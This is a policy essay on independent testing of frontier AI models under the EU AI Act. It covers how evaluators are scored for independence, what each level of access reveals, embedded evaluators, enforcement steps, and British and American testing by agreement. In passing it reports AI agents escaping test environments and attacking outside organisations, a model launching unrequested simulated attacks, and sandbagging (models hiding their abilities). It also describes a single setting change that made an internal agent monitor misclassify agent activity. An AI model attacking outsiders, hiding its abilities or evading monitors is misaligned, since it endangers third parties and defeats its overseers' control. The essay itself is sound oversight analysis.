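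Companies and regulators could easily disagree about who is "adequately qualified" or "independent", so the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission, the office selected 20 organisations for their experience in testing models or their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part.

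Under the proposal, a qualified evaluator must understand both the danger in question and how to run a good test. To be independent, an evaluator must be free of managerial, financial and operational influence from the provider. Managerial influence could mean that a provider's executive sits on the evaluator's board, financial influence could mean fees or shares, and operational influence could mean that the provider chooses the tasks or edits the report.

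The proposal was generally well received, though it also drew questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying how the scoring works and how to judge financial and managerial independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in its October report, which isn't binding. Many participants test models themselves, so they were commenting on rules that might later decide who can hire them. This was hard to avoid because few other people know what a competent evaluation involves.

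Any such system has to combine the scores for qualification and independence, and setting a separate minimum for each would work better than averaging them. Suppose a firm of virologists has run excellent tests for years but gets 70% of its income from the provider that now wants to hire it. On invented scales from 0 to 10, it might score 9 for qualification and 3 for independence. Its average would be 6, the same as a competitor that scores 6 on each, but its expertise wouldn't make it less afraid of losing its main client. With a minimum of 5 on each score, the competitor could start at once, while the firm would first have to reduce its dependence on that client.

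A single grade for each evaluator would also be misleading, because qualification depends on the risk being tested and independence depends on the provider. The virologists may be poorly qualified to run a cyber test, and they may be completely independent of a different provider. An evaluator that covers all four of the Code's risks and might work for ten providers would need four qualification scores and ten independence scores.

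The system applies to organisations that providers hire. In its June call for participants, the European Commission excluded the requirements for scientific panel members and for experts the Commission may appoint to test a model, because the Act has separate rules for both.

### What an evaluator can learn from each kind of access

Even a well-qualified, independent evaluator can reach only the conclusions its access allows. The table uses the example of the five criminals who want to attack a hospital network.

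| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | Whether the criminals could get help despite the safeguards | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether the model can take over the network | Whether a model that failed was holding back |
| The model's internal activity, or permission to train it further | Whether the model was probably hiding the skill | How the company uses and controls the model |
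| The company's logs, monitoring systems and staff | Whether its own AI agents have tried such an attack, and whether anyone noticed | What the public will do with the model after release |

Anyone with an account can test the product on sale, and a serious failure is worth knowing about no matter who finds it. But the company might close the tester's account or sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where many speakers wanted legal and technical "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, said one obstacle she had met was the lack of protection against retaliation.

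Government testers often get more access. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers frequently give CAISI, the American government's testing centre, models with reduced or no safeguards. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Access to a model's internals, or permission to train it, can help reveal hidden abilities, as in AISI's sandbagging contest, but giving evaluators either one over the internet is risky for the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that an attacker who stole an evaluator's login might copy the model, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. An evaluator working in the company's offices, on its computers, can get the same access with less risk of theft.

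Some dangers can't be found by testing the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the worst loss-of-control risks may come from models that developers use internally long before release, and may depend as much on the monitoring around a model as on the model itself. The attack on Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests, so an evaluator who waited for the finished product would have been too late. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluations and has since won work of this kind, but that doesn't weaken the example.

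An evaluator with access to a company's logs and staff does not necessarily have the other kinds of access. When METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, investigated that attack from inside OpenAI, they could read records of what the agents had done but could not question the model involved. An evaluator should therefore report each kind of access separately, because a term like "deep access" does not specify which kinds it had.

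AISI tests new models under voluntary agreements with developers, who can also withdraw access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter from September 2026 in which AISI said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned against assuming that such arrangements are permanent.

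European evaluators could face the same problem. A company that signed the Code would still have to arrange an external test, but it could hire American evaluators. The AI Office would then depend on foreign evaluators for evidence that European ones could not check.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The companies endorsed the idea when it had barely been tried.

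METR ran the first pilot in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Nobody could have found it by testing the model alone, so the finding is probably the best evidence so far that embedding works.

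The investigation at OpenAI lasted six days. The team could ask how OpenAI had compiled its data, and it requested fuller records when the first set had gaps. But it couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less.

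OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about two years of one person's work, compared with three weeks in METR's pilot. It will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Thorough testing and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
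- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the promise. The blogger hopes that this first phase will lead to something closer to it.

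### The terms evaluators wanted

Several groups had published their conditions by then. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for:

1. Independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
2. A range of views, with several organisations covering different risks and free to report their disagreements.
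3. Transparency about methods, findings and access, and a direct line to the company's board.
4. Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. The same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

GovAI's paper goes further on some practical points. Because companies keep changing their models and tools, it recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. It also recommends that evaluators cover at least how companies monitor their internal AI agents, how they limit what those agents can do, and whether the models behave as their developers intend. The table compares these proposals with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, as reported by thezvi.

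| | AI Evaluator Forum | GovAI's paper | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | As for senior staff doing comparable work | The same, with reasons for any refusal | Some of the resources its researchers use |
| Duration | Not specified | Continuous | Four months |
| Public reports | Findings and evidence | At least one every three months | Two |
| What the company may remove | Only material that threatens certain critical interests, such as security, and within a time limit | Sensitive information, narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |

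OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These rights are valuable, but it is worrying that Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. If nobody kept the logs, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. The rule has a purpose, because engineers can be wrong and may speak more freely if a casual remark can't end up in a public report. But evaluators most need staff to tell them what the logs don't show. OpenAI could let Apollo publish such a statement without naming the employee, alongside the company's reply.

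Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Readers of the report can then see exactly which claims the evaluators checked, but a developer might make claims only about the things it does well. GovAI's paper proposes that evaluators look for problems nobody has thought of, which requires a wider remit.

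The two approaches are compatible if the claims are broad enough. Anthropic would never have made a public claim about the obscure setting that METR found, but a claim such as "we monitor all our internal agents" would have covered it. Evaluators should also be able to add their own claims.

### The price of being a guest

Evaluators who work inside a company learn which documents to ask for and which engineer to talk to, and they can compare what managers tell them with what they see. But they also depend on the company, which issues their passes, decides what "relevant" access means, and can choose not to invite them back. Even without pressure, they may find it harder to criticise people they have worked alongside for months.

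Charnock and colleagues think careful terms can deal with most of the difficulties. The evaluator would keep editorial control of the report and state whether any redaction affects its conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and to a government body if nothing else worked. The company would publish its response to the recommendations.

Some of the paper's options mainly protect the company, though. One is an exit clause that would let the company withdraw before publication. A company could use this to suppress an unfavourable report, so the clause would be acceptable only if the withdrawal became public, along with the evaluator's account of how much of the work was done.

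The paper also suggests a "cooling-off" period before evaluators can join the company's competitors, to protect its secrets. Whether evaluators can join the company they have just evaluated matters more for their independence. American banking law addresses this by barring certain senior examiners, for a year, from paid work for institutions they have supervised.

When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. Embedded evaluators at AI companies have no comparable right to enter and need an invitation. What they learn may embarrass the company or come out in court. In one American case, a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. While embedding remains voluntary, only the companies that take part bear these risks.

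On balance, the deeper access is worth having, but evaluators working inside a company depend on their host. That dependence is little reason to doubt them when they report a flaw with evidence. When they report no problems, though, readers need to know what the company refused to show them and how much they had to lose by being critical.

The AI Office is now asking how independent testing should work. It plans an online workshop for January 2027, and the European Commission lists questions on three subjects. The office has not proposed answers.

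- **Qualifications:** what embedded evaluators need beyond the ordinary criteria, how to count work they did under confidentiality agreements, and whether a regulator should grade them publicly.
- **Access:** which models, data, logs and incident records they should see, for how long, and how to settle disputes about the scope.
- **Publication:** what they may publish, on what grounds and for how long a provider may delay or redact it, and how a report should mark what is missing.

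It may also discuss cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators.

Some of these problems have fairly straightforward answers. Evaluators could show their confidential reports to the AI Office, which already receives sensitive material from providers. They could also publish a list of every refusal of access without revealing secrets. Disputes about scope are harder, because the company controls the building. The AI Office could at least hear both sides and treat an unreasonable refusal as a weakness in the provider's case for release. That would give the provider a reason to agree even if embedding stays voluntary.

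### Three American approaches

American states have begun to require outside checks by law, and their requirements differ. California's SB 53 relies on company reports, requiring developers of the most advanced models to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. An embedded evaluation could supply evidence for this summary.

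Under Illinois' SB 315, large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. From 2028, each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these requirements.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR also reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators have an unequal relationship with the companies and may have conflicts of interest.

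| Arrangement | Who picks the outsider | Who pays | What the outsider judges against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The provider | Normally the provider | The Code's rules on testing, with the provider's own risk tiers |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The law's requirements, including the duty to publish a framework |
| White House accord | Apparently the company | Apparently the company | No common standard |
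| Testing by CAISI or AISI | The government, if the developer agrees | The public | The institute's own tests |

The word "audit" can suggest more than the Illinois law requires. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows accounting's distinction between an audit and assurance. An audit checks a business's records and statements against its activities, usually afterwards, while assurance also examines the processes that produced them and can take place throughout development. An auditor in Illinois could find that a company had not done what the law requires. But a company with an undemanding framework might pass easily, and the auditor does not have to test for biological or cyber-attack capability.

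The Code is stronger on testing because it requires outsiders to test the model, but it makes an exception when the company considers its latest model "similarly safe or safer". Illinois has the advantage that its annual audit takes place even then. The two rules would work well together, since an auditor could check whether a company had applied the exception honestly.

In all three arrangements that involve private evaluators, the company appears to choose its evaluators. The AI Office's scoring system could limit that choice in Europe if the office uses it to reject evaluators that are weak or not independent.

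### Too few evaluators, and who should pay them

A strict scoring system might leave some providers with no assessor to hire. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to run embedded assessments, and those that are may have to move staff from pre-release testing to do this work. METR has already worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

If ten providers, about the number that the Code's chairs expected it to cover, each hosted two teams of six, the size of Apollo's, all year round, they would need about 120 full-time evaluators in total. All would have to understand advanced models, and some would also need to know virology or network security. Kim and colleagues observe that training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage.

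The cost of testing makes the shortage worse. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several AI agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to test on ExploitBench, not counting engineers' time. A small group that can't afford this has to find a donor or ask the developer for free credits. If it takes the credits, it depends on the developer even if it never accepts a fee.

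Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, think the present funding is unsustainable. They cite research on financial auditing which found that auditors' financial incentives bias findings in management's favour. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about evaluators who used to work for an AI company and still own shares they can't yet sell.

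It may be fair for companies to pay for testing, but not for each one to choose its evaluator and negotiate the fee. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions prohibit pay that depends on the findings, but they allow an ordinary fee from a client who may not hire the evaluator again after a harsh report. The forum therefore also wants funding that would continue after such a report.

Koivula and Tlaie point to the TÜV inspection system as a model. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. AI providers could similarly pay into a common fund for evaluators, whom an independent body would assign to each provider. If the 120 evaluators each cost €250,000 a year, including overheads, the fund would need €30 million a year, or an average of €3 million per provider. Larger companies could pay more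 than smaller ones.

A fund like this would probably require changing the Code, under which providers arrange their own external evaluations. In the meantime, the AI Office could ask evaluators to disclose what share of their income comes from the provider and what other business they have with it. It could also ask for contracts that run for several years, with the fee fixed in advance and no right for the provider to cancel because of a finding. An evaluator that had just published a report embarrassing to the provider could then still pay its staff while working on the next one.

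## How the regulator tests a model itself and acts on the result

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand a provider's documents and test a model itself, rather than having to rely on evaluators whom the provider picks and pays. The Commission, to which the office belongs, can then request changes or impose a fine. By early December the AI Office had publicly used only the power to demand information, so the later steps are easiest to explain with an invented case.

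### From a suspicious score to a fine

Suppose the company in the hospital example has released its model and has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion a year. It told the AI Office that the model took over the simulated network in 15% of attempts, half the rate that would have triggered stronger safeguards. Two months later, an outside researcher shows that slightly different instructions make the model succeed much more often.

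| Step | Trigger | Who decides | The company's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance, or the scientific panel has justified a request | The Commission | To know the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting the European AI Board | To know the reasons and deadline for access, and to object to the experts |
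| Measures (Article 93) | The company isn't complying, or an evaluation has raised serious, well-founded concern about a systemic risk | The Commission | To offer commitments of its own if the AI Office opens a dialogue |
| Proceedings and fine (Article 101) | The company, deliberately or through negligence, broke the rules, gave misleading information, refused access or ignored a requested measure | The Commission | To see the findings and the file, to reply, and to go to court |

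The AI Office first asks for the records of all 20 attempts. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before that, but it doesn't have to. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lawyers may answer for the company, which remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The company replies that it counted five refusals as failures and kept only the final scores.

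That reply is insufficient, so *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to test the model. The office could also have tested it to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the panel. It runs a version that doesn't refuse requests on 100 simulated networks that differ enough for the results to count as independent. The model gains control of 45 networks, which gives a 95% interval of 35–55% for its success rate, all above the company's trigger of 30%.

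The company hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the Act doesn't prohibit dangerous capabilities. The product on sale may have filters that stop the five criminals, so the AI Office has to test the filters as well. If they are weak, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company instead promises better filters and an outside test of them, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action.

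The Commission can fine the company if it concludes that the original test was negligent, or if the company breaks its promise. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). That is €60 million for this company and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The 7% maximum given in some press reports applies to AI practices that the Act bans. In setting the amount, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

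### What the procedural rules do for the quality of a test

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its source code and the computers that run it. The access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have, but it must suit the purpose of the evaluation. With the weights, testers can train the model further to check for hidden abilities.

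The Commission can also set a minimum speed, which matters because a single test can take many hours. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve AISI's hardest cyber range. At that pace, forty runs would take almost 26 days one after another, but less than three days with ten at a time. A company that allowed only one run at a time could limit the AI Office to a handful of attempts without refusing any request.

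AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the March draft of these rules, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). It called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and wanted the rule to mention only access that is necessary and proportionate. It also complained that a company could not contest the terms before complying. The final regulation keeps employee-level access as an option, which seems right because a fixed list could soon leave out whatever a new kind of test needs. The complaint about contesting the terms is stronger, because although a company can ask for more time or take the Commission to court, a court case doesn't normally suspend the decision.

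Another rule lets the Commission have the company switch off logging that would record the testers' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. Otherwise the company could read the questions, train the model to do worse on them and present the lower score as an improvement. In a cyber test, however, the company's monitoring might provide the first sign that an agent is attacking outsiders, so the AI Office would need its own monitoring in place before asking the company to turn anything off. The draft would have made companies "disable and remove" their logging, but the final text only requires them to disable it.

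The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the test. In judging their independence, it must consider:

- whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider;
- contracts with this provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier evaluations they carried out for the Commission.

Earlier work for the Commission is a sensible factor to include, because an expert who hopes for another appointment may be too ready to find fault. The Commission has to weigh these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies anyone. METR and Apollo Research signed agreements with OpenAI in November, so the Commission would have to consider those agreements even if it wanted them to test a competitor's model. Banning everyone with such ties would probably exclude many of the people who know how to do the testing.

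The Commission can find experts through public procurement or an open call, which can also produce a standing list for later cases. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is the quickest route, and it already holds their declarations of interest. But if a member had voted for an alert about the model, the company could claim they had already made up their mind. An alert needs 31 votes out of 60, so the Commission could usually choose someone who had not supported it.

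A company can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may then dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they don't meet the criteria. This high standard of proof stops companies from using objections to delay a test. But a reasonable doubt may not be enough to remove an expert, so the Commission needs to choose experts carefully at the start.

If criminals were already using the model against hospitals, the Commission would not have to wait for the test. Before opening proceedings, it can order interim measures against an urgent risk of serious damage, including keeping a model off the market. The AI Office could then contain the danger while taking the weeks needed for a good test. But the Commission must have initial evidence that the company broke the Act, so an alarming test score may not be enough. A company might also challenge the power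 itself, because the regulation is meant to set out arrangements for evaluations and proceedings, and Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures.

After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft. It can write up to 50 pages and attach evidence. The 21-day minimum is short for a dispute about a test, because the Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most tests. To repeat the AI Office's work properly, a company would need an extension, and the Commission should normally grant one when the finding depends on a test score.

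The Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the legal certainty it offered and made seven recommendations to make the procedure robust enough for rigorous, independent evaluations. The final text gave companies an extra week to reply and changed the period over which experts' past contracts are checked from 12 months to "at least" 12 months.

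### Evidence that can survive a legal challenge

In court, the company's lawyers would try to show that the AI Office tested the wrong version, gave the model unrealistic help or chose its scoring rule afterwards. The regulation doesn't prescribe how to document a test, but the 45% result would be much easier to defend if the AI Office could produce:

- a digital fingerprint of the weights, with proof that the company was selling the same version;
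- a protocol dated before the first run, with rules for counting refusals and cheating;
- complete records of every run, including discarded ones, with the tools, settings and computing budget;
- the grading instructions, and an expert check on a sample of the marks;
- the result of a second team that followed the same protocol;
- the experts' declarations, and the Commission's reasons for considering them independent.

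These records matter even more when the company's logging is off, because the AI Office then holds the only full account of the test.

The company receives the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts removed. It can also name outside lawyers and technical experts who may read the unredacted file but may not share its contents with the company. This arrangement suits hazardous tests because, for example, an independent virologist could check the questions in a biological test for the company without revealing them to it. In exceptional circumstances the Commission may withhold a document even from these experts, but a finding based on a secret test would be much harder to defend.

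The company has no right to see the scientific panel's internal documents. If ten members thought the protocol was flawed, the company's lawyers might never find out. The Commission could reduce suspicion by voluntarily disclosing serious disagreements about method.

The evidence also has to match the legal claim. A 45% success rate shows what the model can do, but not that the company's own test fell below the state of the art. To show that, the Commission would need evidence of what competent testers were doing at the time, perhaps from other providers' reports or an opinion the panel had already published. A method that appeared six months later would prove little about whether the company was negligent.

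The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years (longer if a court case suspends it). A company may stop offering a model long before the case ends, so the AI Office should arrange early on for someone to preserve a copy.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August 2026. On 1 September its spokesman said it had sent requests about safety and copyright to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Commissioner Virkkunen, only about 10 companies received requests about safety, while about 20 received requests about copyright.

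The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they also covered how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations. According to TVN24, Virkkunen also said the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. Companies are likely to follow such guidance from their regulator, even if it isn't binding.

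In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily supplied documents about the incidents in which their agents attacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, the AI Office found these documents insufficient.

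The follow-up questions of 6 November were about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This seriously limits Article 91, because a company can't disclose incidents it hasn't noticed, though testers with access to its logs might find more.

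The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found an infringement.

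### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act didn't apply when the incidents happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes two relevant passages. One exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The other, in the preamble, excludes models used before release solely for "research, development and prototyping activities".

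A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal clashes. The interpretation has practical appeal because an agent's attack can do the same harm whether or not the agent is officially a prototype. But a model normally comes under the Act by being placed on the market, and breaking into a company's systems isn't clearly the same thing.

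The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument also lets the AI Office ask about containment before anything escapes. The argument is weaker for a model that the company never releases, because the Act may not treat the company as that model's provider.

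The answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved could settle part of the dispute, because a model already on sale has lost the exemption for unreleased models, even if its provider is still testing it. For models not yet on sale, only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams could see models before release and learn of accidents without waiting for a report. Article 92 can already provide employee-level access, but only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose and deadline. A permanent presence would probably require the companies' consent or a change in the law. If lawmakers changed the law, they could also state whether the Act covers models still in testing.

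### Testing by agreement in Britain and America

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have much more testing experience than the AI Office, but neither can legally compel a developer to hand over a model.

| | AI Office | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The AI Act | Agreement with the developer | Agreement with the developer |
| Access before release | Legally disputed | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
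| Can demand documents or weights | Yes | No | No |
| Can impose changes or fines | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |
| Testing so far | No evaluation under Article 92 announced by early December 2026 | Regular published tests of leading models | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

Agreements with developers give testers earlier access to models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while the company could still change it, AISI found that the model carried out unrequested attacks in simulation. Developers also have less reason to involve lawyers when the tester can't fine them, and they may discuss a weakness more openly. CAISI often gets versions with reduced safeguards, which the AI Office might have to demand by formal decision.

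The institutes depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for all of this. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and AISI had no legal remedy. It also could not order OpenAI to supply the summaries of Astra's reasoning that were missing from its tests. The institutes can publish an alarming result, but the developer decides whether to act on it.

The EU could combine voluntary testing with legal powers. Anthropic has offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA could test models by agreement, while the AI Office reserved its legal powers for companies that refused or gave unconvincing answers. They would need a clear rule on which findings ENISA must pass to the AI Office. Without one, companies might treat every voluntary test as the start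 of an investigation.

### Whether the AI Office can do the work

The AI Office's main constraint is staffing, the subject of the Agence Europe headline. Shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, or about four for each company that received the safety questions. Apollo's embedded evaluation at OpenAI will take about two person-years. Doing the same at ten companies would occupy half of those 40 people for a year, and the safety staff also have to read the companies' reports, follow up incidents and support the panel.

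A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, four times the present safety staff if the jobs are comparable. In October, Uuk (2026) also reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the pace and resourcing of enforcement had drawn criticism within the EU.

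The AI Office would need far more money to test for biological uplift than for cyber-attack capability. Once someone has built a cyber range as hard as AISI's, forty runs on it would cost less than $20,000 in computing. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would cost about $8 million. The office could therefore afford to check many providers' cyber claims, but for biological uplift it would have to rely on shared trials that serve several cases.

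The office can hire contractors to build and run tests, and they can supply virologists and network specialists it would struggle to recruit permanently. But it still needs its own staff who can specify a good test, notice poor work and explain the result to a judge. It would make sense to contract out building and running the tests, and to keep the scoring rules and interpretation in-house.

The AI Office should sign such contracts before it has a particular model to investigate. It has two weeks to decide what to do about a qualified alert, and it can't hold a tender, vet a contractor and build a test network in that time. With a standing list of experts and a test network already known to work, it could at least begin the evaluation while the evidence was still current.
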